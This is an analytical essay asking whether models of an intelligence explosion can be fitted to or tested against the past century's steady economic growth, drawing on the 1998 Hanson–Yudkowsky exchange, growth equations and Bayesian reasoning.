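# Can a model of intelligence explosion be fitted to or tested against the past century's economic growth?

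## The models, the growth record and what it means to test one against the other

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines design successively better machines until machine intelligence far exceeds the human level. The statistician I. J. Good gave the best-known statement of the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good concluded that humans would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

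The argument rests on a feedback loop, in which more of a quantity makes that quantity grow faster. Here the quantity is a system's ability, including its ability to design machines, and the loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. How far the process runs depends on the loop's strength, meaning how much a change in ability changes its growth. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) represents this strength with k, a number borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about. If k for intelligence is below one, each improvement leads to a smaller one and the process fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, ability compounds at a moderate pace, and if k is far above one, it explodes. Good's conclusion that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow therefore requires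 an estimate of k, which his paragraph does not give.

Good (1962) had published an earlier version of the hypothesis in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby Newton, teaching it how it was built and asking it for a larger and cheaper successor. An "explosive" development in science would follow, which an endnote defines as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". The hypothesis has therefore been about unprecedented growth from the start, which makes it awkward to relate to past growth.

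### Intelligence explosion and economic speed-up

On the first page of the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a much faster economy. The example is a model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which computers run emulations of scanned human brains. Once a firm can buy a skilled worker as easily as it buys a computer, the world economy in Hanson's model doubles in a matter of months. The speed comes from the number of workers. No machine in the model is smarter than the smartest human, and none invents a smarter machine.

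Recent models of AI and the economy can also leave out the question of whether AI improves itself. Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026), writing for the institute of the AI company Anthropic, take possible paths of AI capability as given and calculate how each would affect output, wages and employment. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and output grows by 15 percent a year. That would be much faster than current growth, but only half the 30 percent a year that is the threshold for "explosive growth" in this literature. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), who thinks the case for an intelligence explosion is weak, likewise treats the economic claims separately in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, as contentious but worth serious consideration.

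The number of transistors in a computer can also grow enormously while output per person grows no faster than before. Charles I. Jones, an economist at Stanford, observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer today holds 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but that nobody is 100 million times more productive as a result.

### Three kinds of growth

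"Explosion" is a claim about the shape of a curve. Let y be whatever is growing (a machine's ability, a country's income), let t be time in years, and let a be a fixed positive number. The expression dy/dt is the speed at which y rises. Three short equations then cover most of the debate:

- dy/dt = a (linear growth)
- dy/dt = ay (exponential growth)
- dy/dt = ay² (hyperbolic growth)

Under linear growth, y gains the same amount every year however large it is, so there is no feedback. Under exponential growth, the gain is proportional to y, so the percentage growth rate stays at a and every doubling takes the same time, about 35 years if a is 0.02.

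Squaring y makes the percentage growth rate proportional to y. With a at 0.02, growth runs at 2 percent a year when y is 1, 4 percent when y is 2 and 30 percent when y is 15. Starting from y = 1, each doubling takes half as long as the one before (25 years, then 12.5, then 6.25), so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years. The formula for hyperbolic growth from a starting level y₀ is y = y₀ / (1 − a·y₀·t), and its denominator reaches zero at t = 1/(a·y₀), which is 50 years in this example. The hyperbolic equation is the only one of the three that reaches infinity at a finite date.

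| Value of y, starting at 1 with a = 0.02 | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| Year 25 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| Year 40 | 1.80 | 2.23 | 5.00 |
| Year 49 | 1.98 | 2.66 | 50.00 |
| Year 50 | 2.00 | 2.72 | infinite |

After ten years the curves still lie within about 4 percent of one another. After forty-nine nobody could confuse them.

No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the finite date is best read as the point by which the equation must have stopped being true. Yudkowsky gets a similar blow-up by supposing that researchers run on the computers they are improving. Computing speed then doubles in 18 months, again in 9, again in 4.5, and so on, growing beyond any limit within 36 months. He means only the qualitative claim seriously, that research should go substantially faster if researchers can use its results to think faster, and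 doesn't offer the timeline as a forecast.

Exponential and hyperbolic growth differ so much that the choice between them decides what counts as an explosion. Thorstad calculates that at 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, it doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. Thorstad also distinguishes two senses of "accelerate". An exponential curve accelerates in the sense that it adds more units each year, but its percentage growth rate stays constant. Here, acceleration means a rise in the percentage rate, which is the usual measure of growth.

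### The record

Output, or gross domestic product, is the value of everything an economy produces in a year. Income per person is output divided by population. Productivity is output relative to inputs, most simply output per hour of work. Research input is the effort to find new ideas, which economists measure by the number of researchers or by research spending.

Economists studying long-run growth look at the "frontier", the country or countries with the most advanced technology and the highest incomes, and for the past century or so they have mostly used the United States to represent it. Income per person there rose from about 3,000 dollars in 1870 to more than 50,000 in 2014, in constant prices, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2015). Growth averaged about 2 percent a year and was so steady that on a logarithmic scale, where exponential growth appears as a straight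 line, the whole series stays close to a line with that slope. The Great Depression cut income per person by almost 20 percent in four years, but by 1939 the economy was passing its earlier peak.

American growth averaged 2.06 percent a year from 1900 to 1950 and 2.16 percent from 1950 to 2007. Jones warns against reading much into the difference, since growth in the later period was fast until 1973 (2.50 percent), slow until 1995 (1.82 percent) and then partly recovered. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021) also sees no sign of acceleration at the frontier since 1900, and if anything a recent slowdown, though he adds that the pattern is less tidy for England and for Western Europe as a whole. The American data give the clearest picture, but the claim that holds more widely is only that growth has been about 2 percent a year, with no discernible upward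 trend.

The steady growth rate is odd given how much technology and research investment changed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the published version of Jones's 2026 essay: electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived, and apparently none of them changed the long-run growth rate. The rate also stayed constant while American investment in research, software and other intellectual property rose from around 1 percent of output in the 1930s to more than 6 percent in recent years (Jones 2023, *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth*).

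The AI of the 2020s has not changed the growth trend so far either. American output per hour has grown at 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, against 2.2 percent since 1947, according to the December release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the highest in six years, but quarterly figures are volatile, and the gain over the full twelve months was 2.4 percent.

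Growth did accelerate over a longer stretch of history. According to DeLong's *The Reality of Economic Growth*, world output per person grew at perhaps 0.15 percent a year between 1500 and 1800, roughly 1 percent in the nineteenth century and about 2 percent in the twentieth. Davidson reports that a simple curve fitted to twelve thousand years of total world output goes to infinity by 2047. Economists have tried to explain both the long acceleration and the steady century after it with models in which population and ideas reinforce each other. The narrower dispute is about the steady century.

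### Fitting, refuting and shifting the odds

To ask whether a model "agrees with the data" is to run together three things that data can do for it.

Fitting a model means using data to set its parameters, the numbers that its equations leave open. If the exponential equation describes American income, the record since 1870 puts a at about 0.02. Fitting assumes that the equation has the right form, and a good fit may not be much of an achievement. Jones notes that economists designed all the modern theories of growth with the steady 2 percent in mind, so the fact that those theories match it is not an independent test of them.

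Data can refute a model by showing that something it rules out has happened. A hyperbolic model published in 1960 by Heinz von Foerster and colleagues predicted that world population would go to infinity by 2026. Population is still finite in 2026, and its growth had begun to flatten decades earlier. Similarly, if American income per person had followed dy/dt = ay², starting from 2 percent growth in 1900, it would have become infinite in 1950. But a failed prediction refutes a model only if the model implies that prediction. Good guessed in 1962 that the explosive development would come in 1978. The date was wrong, but that does not refute the argument that a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one.

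Most evidence is weaker than that and only makes a hypothesis more or less probable. Suppose a family wonders whether the battery in its smoke alarm is dead. For a year nobody burns anything and the alarm is silent. It would have been silent whether or not the battery was dead, so the family has learned nothing about the battery. Then somebody burns the toast, and the alarm stays silent. If a working alarm misses smoke like that one time in twenty and a dead one misses it every time, this silence is twenty times as probable with a dead battery as with a good one.

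That factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. If the family had put the odds of a dead battery at 1 to 9, multiplying by 20 makes them 20 to 9, which raises the probability from 10 percent to about 69 percent. The quiet year had a likelihood ratio of 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. If the alarm sounded even once, the ratio would be zero and the dead-battery hypothesis would be refuted, because an alarm with a dead battery cannot sound.

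The alarm has a parameter too, the density of smoke at which it goes off. Data identify a parameter when changing its value changes what the model implies about those data. A year of clean air does not identify the alarm's threshold, and ten more years would not either, because the alarm would stay silent whether the threshold was low or high. Burning a few slices of toast to different degrees with a smoke meter running would identify it, at least within a range.

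Can the economic growth of the past century set the parameters of a model of intelligence explosion, or refute it? If it can do neither, does it still make such an explosion more or less probable? One plausible argument that the growth record is relevant is that people have reinvested their discoveries in making more discoveries for decades, and world output has grown roughly exponentially, which looks like a k just above one. On this argument, there is no clear reason why a change from carbon to silicon should alter that. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed the attribution. He replies that people could never reinvest their discoveries in better brains, so the growth data did not include that feedback loop.

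## The objection and the exchange that produced it

The objection developed in September 1998, when Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a mailing list. Hanson had organised a debate about the "singularity", the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge's name for the change he expected once superhuman intelligence exists. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, including Good and Yudkowsky (*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson 1998). Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. The debate was then open to anyone from 6 to 20 September on the Extropians list, whose members shared an interest in radical technological change.

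*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998), Hanson's selection of fifteen messages, shows that he brought up the growth record within two days. He took Vinge to be claiming that progress speeds up as the processors involved get faster. Hanson saw two problems with this claim if progress means growth in world output. Growth had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before about 1900, although human brains had not become faster. It then barely changed while computer processors became enormously faster. Hal Finney, another member of the list, answered that the world's computers might still be too weak, compared with the world's brains, to make a visible contribution. Hanson found that plausible, but calculated that on that assumption an economy dominated by computers would double perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure that this was fast enough for Vinge.

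Finney held that the cause was already at work but too small to see, so growth data should start to respond as computers catch up with brains. Yudkowsky went further and held that the cause was missing altogether.

### Which parts of the past count

Yudkowsky was defending the idea of a "seed AI", a program that makes itself more intelligent by rewriting itself. Hanson asked where his conclusions about how fast it would improve came from, if not from analogy with other cases of growing intelligence. In his reply of 8 September, Yudkowsky wrote that he had designed the seed AI and was explaining how he thought it would work. He argued that this was "not a time for analogic reasoning" because nature contains no self-enhancing intelligences. Evolution is separate from the humans it improves, whereas a seed AI would improve itself, and he expected this difference to produce a very different trajectory,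 with sudden leaps and hard bottlenecks.

Hanson thought human experience was highly relevant. He argued that smarter creatures are better at making any given improvement, but they make the easy ones first, and these effects oppose each other. He also argued that the whole economy improves together, and that most of its growth comes from many small improvements. In a message of 10 September he added that human cultures already change themselves by changing what adults teach the young. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky was using an analogy after all, since he based the leaps and bottlenecks he expected on his impression of the history of AI research.

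Yudkowsky's answer that evening expressed the difference mathematically. For a self-improving AI, he wrote, y' = P(y), meaning that the rate of progress depends on how much progress there has already been. In human history, the rate depended on something else, such as evolution or technology. He immediately added that he would bet everything he owned against a real AI following this equation. He used it to show what was wrong with other people's analogies, and he based his actual expectations on thinking through how the AI would work.

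Yudkowsky's equation, y' = P(y), doesn't separate a seed AI from ordinary economic growth as cleanly as he suggested. Ordinary exponential growth, y' = ay, has the same form, and it describes a century of American income quite well. The two cases differ in what y means. In the income equation y is what people produce, while in Yudkowsky's it includes the intelligence of whoever is doing the improving.

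On 17 September Hanson defined "explosive growth" as sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy, and asked Yudkowsky which known growth processes he would accept as relevant. His ten candidates included recent world economic growth, scientific progress, AI research and computer hardware. He also listed biological evolution, the taming of animals, how cities grow, how companies adapt, and how people, animals and individual computer programs learn. If none of these was relevant, the claim rested on theory alone, and Hanson wanted to know whether Yudkowsky could state that theory concisely, where he had got it, whether anyone else used it, and what empirical evidence could support it.

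Yudkowsky replied five hours later, "None, of course." He called reasoning by analogy "worthless", whether the analogy was for or against a singularity. He wrote that even the argument from Moore's law was "specious" unless it came from a computing researcher who could describe exactly how to reach a given level. (Moore's law is strictly the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but in this exchange it means that computer speed does.) He didn't "know or care about" very rapid economic growth. He expected a specific event, the creation of a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power, and he believed the reasons for expecting it were accessible only to people with technical knowledge.

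Yudkowsky's answer, "None", claimed more than he needed. Hanson's list included AI research and learning programs, and Yudkowsky had been citing EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that modified its own rules of thumb. He had also argued from the printing press and the rise of the Cro-Magnons. One can reject economic growth as a guide to self-improving machines because it lacked the feature that is supposed to matter, without rejecting every analogy. That narrower claim is the one worth examining, but it still doesn't answer Hanson's question about empirical support. Hanson kept pressing the point for years, arguing in *Foom Debate, Again* that theories of growth with a record of use should shape how people think about AI.

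### The recursive Moore's law model

The next day, Hanson asked for units of measurement. He wrote that "a billion times human power" is unclear because machines are already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can command, and using economic growth rates to identify when an explosion happens. He expected anyone who rejected these measures to propose others. Hanson could therefore use growth figures to detect an explosion and, perhaps, to judge from past growth whether to expect one. Yudkowsky's objection concerns only the second use.

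Half an hour later, in a message headed "The Moore's Law Argument", Hanson quoted a passage from Yudkowsky's web essay "Staring into the Singularity". It was the closest thing to a coherent argument for explosive economic growth that he had seen. In the passage, computers double in speed every two years while ordinary human minds do the research. They reach human equivalence around 2035, and ten years later humans are a vanishing share of the world's total intelligence. By then the researchers are themselves computers, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. This is the runaway that took 36 months in the earlier example, but with a first doubling of two years it takes

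2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which the computing power is infinite.

The result depends on the assumptions that each doubling takes two years of research time, however many doublings came before it, and that the researchers think as fast as their computers run.

Hanson turned the passage into a general rule connecting the doubling time of computer hardware with the amount of computation used in research. He found it unclear whose computation counts, so he tested two versions. One counts all of humanity and its computers, and the other counts only the people and machines that work on computer hardware.

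His wording is muddled in several places, mostly because doubling time falls as progress speeds up. Taken literally, the rule he first posted means that more research slows progress. The version in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* corrects three of the slips and leaves two.

| As posted on 18 September | In Hanson's selection | What he must have meant |
|---|---|---|
| The doubling time is "proportional to" research computation | Unchanged | Inversely proportional: twice the computation, half the doubling time |
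| Doubling times "have tracked" the growth of humanity | "have not tracked" | As corrected |
| "near zero doubling times" around 1700 | "very long doubling times" | As corrected: hardware was hardly improving |
| Doubling times "have not increased" in proportion to the number of hardware researchers | Unchanged | Have not fallen in proportion |
| Twice as many researchers would not bring "a doubling" of the doubling time | "a halving" | As corrected |

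With its small errors corrected, the rule is D = c/C, where D is the doubling time, C is the computation used for research, and c is a constant.

If C covers all of humanity, hardware should have improved faster as population grew. But for a long time population grew greatly while computing hardware did not improve at all. World population tripled between 1930 and 1998, so if the doubling time was two years in 1998, the rule implies that it was about six years in 1930. Hanson wrote that doubling times had not followed population this way, though he gave no figures for them. He also asked why the rule should leave out animal brains.

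If C covers only hardware research, the doubling time should have fallen over the previous half-century as the field took on more people. Hanson believed it had not fallen in proportion, and asked whether anyone had figures. In support, he argued that putting lots of people into computer research in 1700 would probably not have helped much, and that doubling the number of researchers next year would probably not halve the doubling time.

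Both checks count researchers, and adding researchers may not have the same effect as making them faster. In the model each researcher thinks faster, which never happened during the period Hanson examined. Yudkowsky made the point himself in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), where he wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years. But Hanson's reading was fair in 1998, because the passage he quoted combines humans and computers in a single total.

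The check on hardware researchers also bears on the assumption that every doubling of computer speed takes the same amount of research. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of researchers doubles every ten years while computer speed doubles every two. Each doubling of speed then takes about 15 percent more researcher-years than the last, since five such increases make a factor of two. If a fixed staff of machine researchers takes on this rising workload, each doubling requires 15 percent more work from researchers who are twice as fast. It therefore takes about 57 percent as long as the one before, and the whole series takes 4.7 years instead of 4. If each doubling took twice as much work as the last, they would all take the same time and there would be no explosion.

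So figures of the kind Hanson asked for could have changed the model's date, or even its conclusion, if extra researchers are a reasonable substitute for extra speed. But those figures would have been about chips and their designers, not world economic growth.

### Illustration or lower bound

Yudkowsky replied within three hours that the passage was an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". He said recursive Moore's law was not even plausible as a scenario, because nothing justified continuing the doublings forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people and the same doubling time. He had called it pessimistic because it also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. He described it as a "least-case argument", meant to show that once AIs can influence the speed of progress,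 "you are no longer dealing with the _human_ progress curve", and the rate of technological progress depends on how far technology has already advanced.

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the human progress curve describes a world in which technology cannot enhance intelligence, so he saw no reason for the curve to continue once technology can. Damien Sullivan, another participant, had already disputed the premise in a message the same day, pointing out that chips help to design chips.

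Hanson replied that the passage was "by far the most technical argument" about timing on Yudkowsky's web pages. He added that the criticisms suggested it might be far too optimistic in some respects, whatever it left out in others, and that Yudkowsky had to defend it if he wanted people to accept it as a plausible lower bound on future growth.

Hanson was right, because a minimum case has to be more certain than the claim it supports, and Yudkowsky had just said that two of the assumptions behind this one were unjustified. Leaving out nanotechnology makes the scenario too slow, but assuming that doublings never get harder makes it too fast, and nobody in the exchange tried to work out which error was larger. The passage can still illustrate how a feedback loop changes the shape of a curve, but it can't establish the minimum speed of a real intelligence explosion.

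In his next message, less than an hour later, Yudkowsky came closest to saying that past data cannot set the model's parameters. He wrote that anyone who wanted the elaborate equations of economic forecasting would not get them. Such equations had never predicted the course of the human race, he argued, so extending them to superintelligence was absurd. He supposed he could "fake up" a graph of power, intelligence and speed by combining EURISKO's results with the history of computer performance, slow changes in intelligence over time and "records of economic revolutions". But he said this would be "a statistical lie", and that he was confident enough in his rough models without dressing them up in mathematics.

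That confidence had little to do with data. In his earlier reply that day, Yudkowsky had written that he believed the singularity would happen because "I, personally, think I can do it". With as much computing power as a human brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years, and that the singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. Refusing to fit curves to irrelevant data is reasonable, but it doesn't support these estimates.

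On 21 September Hanson wrote that there are many reasonable ways to make the concept of intelligence more precise, so his objection was not that it is hard to define. He added that economists know a lot about how intelligence helps economies grow, and that people with intuitions about a singularity had perhaps not tried to express them in those terms. He also accepted that a singularity might happen. In "The Trendline Argument", posted on 27 September, he discussed his own finding that the world economy's doubling time had shortened in several distinct steps over history. He called this the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity and gave it "substantial credence", though he wanted a theoretical model to go with it. The next step on that trend would be an economy that doubles about every two years. Such jumps in growth rates do little to support scenarios in which AI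 becomes godlike within weeks, and Hanson had already contrasted the two.

### The objection as an argument

Yudkowsky does not write outright in any of these messages, or in the comment threads of 2008, that his model makes no predictions about past economic progress, although *Sustained Strong Recursion* includes the related point that human history so far fits equally well with two different accounts of what drives research. The objection therefore has to be assembled from the claim that self-improvement has an equation of its own, the description of past researchers as "constant, unenhanced minds", the remark about leaving the human progress curve, and the refusal to draw a graph from economic records. The third premise below connects these parts, and nobody in 1998 spelled it out.

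1. In the model, the speed of progress depends on the ability of the researchers, and progress raises that ability, because the researchers are machines of the kind they are improving. The strength of this feedback loop decides whether there is an explosion.
2. Throughout the past century the researchers were human, and technology made their brains neither faster nor better.
3. The loop was therefore not operating. Whether it would be strong or weak once machines do the research, the model implies the same path for past economic output, and so does a rival model with no such loop.
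4. Data can set a parameter only if different values of it imply different data. They can favour one hypothesis over another only if they are more probable on that hypothesis.

Two conclusions follow:

5. Past economic growth cannot set the strength of the feedback loop.
6. Past economic growth is no evidence for the model, and no evidence against it. The likelihood ratio between the model and its loop-free rival is 1.

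## Why the past cannot separate models that agree about it

The third premise, that models with and without the feedback loop imply the same past, most needs checking. *Sustained Strong Recursion* contains an example simple enough to check it on. Yudkowsky takes Moore's law, again in the loose sense that computer speed doubles every 18 months, and asks what the doublings depend on. A graph of the law has calendar years on the horizontal axis. But chips get faster because engineers think, experiment and build, so that axis could equally show the time engineers have spent on this work.

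### Calendar time and research time

Let s be computer speed, t calendar time, and y the amount of time the researchers have experienced while working. R is the research function, the curve that gives the level of technology reached after a given amount of research time. There are then two hypotheses about the same graph:

- s = R(t), where speed depends on the calendar
- s = R(y), where speed depends on how long the researchers have been at it

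Human researchers experience one year per calendar year, so y = t and both formulas give the same speed for every date on record. Better measurements of past growth would therefore not help us tell the two formulas apart.

The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil has defended something close to the first hypothesis, silly as it sounds when put like this. Yudkowsky recalls asking him why his chart continued Moore's law unchanged past the point where a thousand-dollar computer has a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil answered on the spot that superintelligent machines were exactly what would keep the law going, and seemed to suggest that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the machines got better at improving them. Yudkowsky's counterexample is a mind that runs a million times as fast as a human one and so does a year of thinking in 31 seconds. It's hard to believe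 that such minds would still need 18 months to design the next chip. This is a good argument, but it rests on an understanding of how research works, not on the data in Kurzweil's chart. Yudkowsky accepts this in the 2008 post, where he writes that measurements do not decide between the two hypotheses and that "prior knowledge of causality" may favour the second.

The hypotheses separate once the researchers are themselves software running on the newest chips. If s = 1 stands for human speed, researchers at speed s experience s years of work in each calendar year, so

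dy/dt = s = R(y).

Yudkowsky solves this without its constants. To put them in, note that doubling every 18 months means R(y) = e^(ky), with k = ln 2 / 1.5 = 0.462 a year. Starting the clock when the researchers move onto the chips (t = 0, y = 0, s = 1) gives

- dy/dt = e^(ky)
- y = −(1/k) ln(1 − kt)
- s = 1/(1 − kt)

The last line is the formula for hyperbolic growth. Its denominator reaches zero at t = 1/k, which is about 2.2 years, or 26 months.

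| Years after the switch | Speed if s = R(t) | Speed if s = R(y) |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| 1 | 1.59 | 1.86 |
| 1.5 | 2.00 | 3.26 |
| 2 | 2.52 | 13.2 |
| 2.16 | 2.72 | infinite |

Yudkowsky's 2013 paper gives 36 months for the same blow-up because it adds up ever shorter doublings, although it presents the differential equation alongside as if it described the same process. The equation gives ten months less because the researchers get their new hardware sooner. In the sum, they upgrade only when speed has doubled, so they work through the first 18 months at human speed. In the equation, they get every small improvement at once and complete the first doubling in 13 months. Each later doubling is also 28 percent shorter than in the sum. If they upgraded only after every fourfold improvement, the total would be four years. The date therefore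 depends on how fast improvements reach the researchers as well as on R, and the human record contains no information about either.

The same calculation works for a research function, R, that includes a stall. Yudkowsky supposes that chips stop improving after 2020 until a breakthrough ten years later. R is then flat for ten years of research time, which researchers thinking 64 times as fast as humans would get through in about eight weeks. If R stayed flat permanently, they would never make further progress. Yudkowsky acknowledged in the comments that a process that feeds back into itself in this way can stall for a billion years, so the feedback loop alone does not guarantee an explosion.

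Yudkowsky did not expect any of this to happen. He had told Hanson in September 1998 that an equation of this kind was "just as worthless" as the argument from Moore's law. It may well be worthless as a forecast, but the objection only requires it to be coherent. If it is, it provides two hypotheses that no observation of human research can tell apart, even though their predictions differ fivefold two years after the switch.

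### Starting at 20 percent

Suppose somebody gives the model with the loop a probability of 20 percent and a loop-free rival the other 80. Suppose also that each model gives the past century's growth figures a probability of 0.003. (Any number will do, as long as it is the same for both.) The updated probability of the loop model is

(0.2 × 0.003) / (0.2 × 0.003 + 0.8 × 0.003) = 0.2.

The 0.003 cancels because both models assign the same probability to a steady century. The evidence therefore doesn't change anyone's confidence in the loop model, whether they started at 1 percent or 90. If the loop model had made a steady century only half as probable as its rival did, a starting confidence of 20 percent would have fallen to 11. The result depends on the two probabilities being equal, and a critic who thinks the loop should already have shown up in the figures disputes that they are.

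If the past century's 2 percent growth is equally likely under the loop model and under ordinary growth, it is evidence neither for nor against the loop model. The hypothesis that all economic growth will stop on 1 January 2050 fits the record just as well, and its likelihood ratio against ordinary growth is also 1. People dismiss that hypothesis because they know of nothing that would make growth stop then. The loop model does name a cause, so the case for it depends entirely on how plausible that cause is.

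On 25 September 1998, Hanson wrote that lots of systems have feedback without growing explosively. He granted that some differential equations do explode, but said that systems that follow them are very rare in practice. He asked why Yudkowsky's models were better than equally simple models without an explosion; he did not object to their simplicity. That is the right question once the growth record can't separate the models, because the equations give no reason to prefer one model over another. Past experience of other systems, such as the rarity Hanson described, can still affect the 20 percent, even if the growth record can't change it afterwards.

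The ratio of 1 also holds only if the model leaves open the date when machines take over research. Anyone who confidently predicted that this would happen by 1990, and that an explosion would follow within a few years, was wrong.

### What the record does say about R

The model has two unknowns, the research function R and the switch. The switch is whether and when researchers start to run at the speed of their own products. Past data don't show the effect of the switch, but they do show R up to the point human researchers have reached.

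The extrapolation beyond that point is also shorter than it looks. In the example with an 18-month doubling time, a thousandfold increase in speed takes ten doublings, or 15 years of research time, which pass in a little over two calendar years. Anyone who expects Moore's law to hold for another 15 years under human engineers already accepts as much of R as this increase requires, though R would have to hold forever for speed to become infinite.

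Whether there is an explosion depends on the shape of R. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, had derived the same equations with W, for "world knowledge", in place of y and V for computer speed. He thought V = e^W "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, so he tried weaker assumptions to see when the singularity would disappear. It remained with V = W², but with V = W growth was only exponential. He found the cases in between hard to analyse.

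If V is a power of W, though, the equation is dW/dt = W^r, and W reaches infinity at a finite date whenever r is above 1 and never does otherwise. The exponent r is the returns to research, the percentage gain in technology from one percent more cumulative research. The closer r is to 1 from above, the longer the blow-up takes. Starting from W = 1, it takes 1 unit of time when r is 2 and 10 units when r is 1.1. Economists have estimated r for many industries and for whole economies, so past data can help estimate at least one of the model's parameters.

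Yudkowsky can't consistently hold that history has no bearing on the model, because he has used history to support it. He argued in 2013 that any regular curve of increasing difficulty that prevented an explosion would "falsely retrodict" that chips progressed less than exponentially under human engineers.

The argument also wrongly treats research effort as constant. If cumulative effort grows exponentially, even an r of 0.5 produces exponential progress, at half the growth rate of effort. A non-explosive curve therefore implies that chips should improve no faster than the cumulative effort behind them. Elsewhere in the paper, Yudkowsky observes that computing power has doubled in less time than Intel's investment in it. If that is right, the conclusion still holds for chips over that period. It doesn't carry over to the whole economy, because most output has nothing to do with how fast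 anyone thinks.

### A loop too weak to see

The objection needs only the premise that the loop contributed too little to the past century's growth for its strength to be estimated from noisy data. As stated, it assumes that the loop was entirely absent, which is probably false, since engineers have long used computers to design computers.

Suppose that the growth rate is g(1 + cm), where g is the rate with only human researchers, m is the share of research that machines do, and c measures how strongly growth responds to that share. Let g be 2 percent a year, let m be 0.1 percent, and let the century's average growth rate be uncertain by 0.3 percentage points. Machines then add 2 × 0.001 × c percentage points to growth. This is within the uncertainty for any c up to 150, so the record is compatible with all those values.

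Very different values of c fit the past century's growth, but they predict different growth if machines later do all the research, so that m is 1. Growth then stays at 2 percent if c is 0, rises to 30 percent (the threshold for explosive growth) if c is 14, and rises to 302 percent if c is 150.

| Share of research done by machines | Largest c that fits | Growth once machines do all research |
|---|---|---|
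| 0.1 percent | 150 | 302 percent |
| 1 percent | 15 | 32 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.5 | 5 percent |

Waiting for more data of the same kind would hardly help. To exclude a c of 14 while machines do 0.1 percent of research, the uncertainty would have to fall below 0.028 points. If good and bad years are independent, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of years, so this would take more than 11,000 years of data. Statisticians call this weak identification, meaning that the parameter affects the data by less than the noise. If machines did 10 percent of research, a c of 14 would add 2.8 points to growth, which would be easy to detect.

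The best single estimate of c can mislead as badly as the range. American growth was 2.06 percent before 1950 and 2.16 percent after. Crediting the whole difference to machines doing 0.1 percent of research in the later period gives a c of about 49, which implies growth of more than 100 percent a year once machines do everything. That estimate is not credible, because a tenth of a point is well within the uncertainty and has many other possible causes. For the same reasons, these figures don't prove that the loop is weak.

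The formula is crude, with no bottlenecks and no way for growth to raise m. Moravec's "most realistic" case does let the machines' contribution build up. Humans contribute research at a steady rate of 1 and computers add V, so dW/dt = 1 + V. When V is small, this amounts to a c of about 1, far below anything a growth record could detect, but the model still ends in a singularity because V keeps rising. With the 18-month doubling time, computer speed is only 0.6 percent above an ordinary exponential curve 11 years before the singularity, 5 percent above it at six and a half years, and 66 percent above it at two. The feedback loop runs the whole time, with no sudden switch, yet for most of the model's history nobody could tell it from a model without the loop.

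*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth in a model of AI research that includes chance. The observer would also have to know m, the share of research that is automated. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), some version of the loop already operates in AI companies, but there is no agreed measure of how far they have automated research. Without one, an observer could not infer c, the strength of the effect, even from a visible jump in growth, because a large share with a weak effect would look the same as a small share with a strong effect.

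### Gases, birds and a pile of uranium

In 2008 Yudkowsky explained the objection by comparing extrapolation from human technology to a self-rewriting AI with extrapolating a bird's flight outside the atmosphere, or the law relating a gas's temperature and compression past the point where the gas becomes a black hole. This seems inconsistent with his earlier verdict that analogies are worthless, and in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* (2010) he again rejected analogy in favour of causal reasoning and the "weak, vague predictions" it permits. These comparisons are legitimate if they only have to show that a certain kind of inference is unsafe.

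The gas example shows that two models can fit the same measurements and still disagree outside them. At constant temperature, halving the volume of a gas doubles its pressure. Laboratory measurements fit that law equally well with or without the gas's own gravity, which is negligible at ordinary densities, but the two versions make completely different predictions about a collapsing star. Physicists can calculate when the collapse comes because they have general relativity, which they have tested on other things. Nobody has a comparable theory of minds. The simple gas law also breaks down long before a black hole forms. Carbon dioxide at 20 °C turns liquid at less than sixty atmospheres, so someone who rightly distrusted the extrapolation but expected a black hole next would have been wrong.

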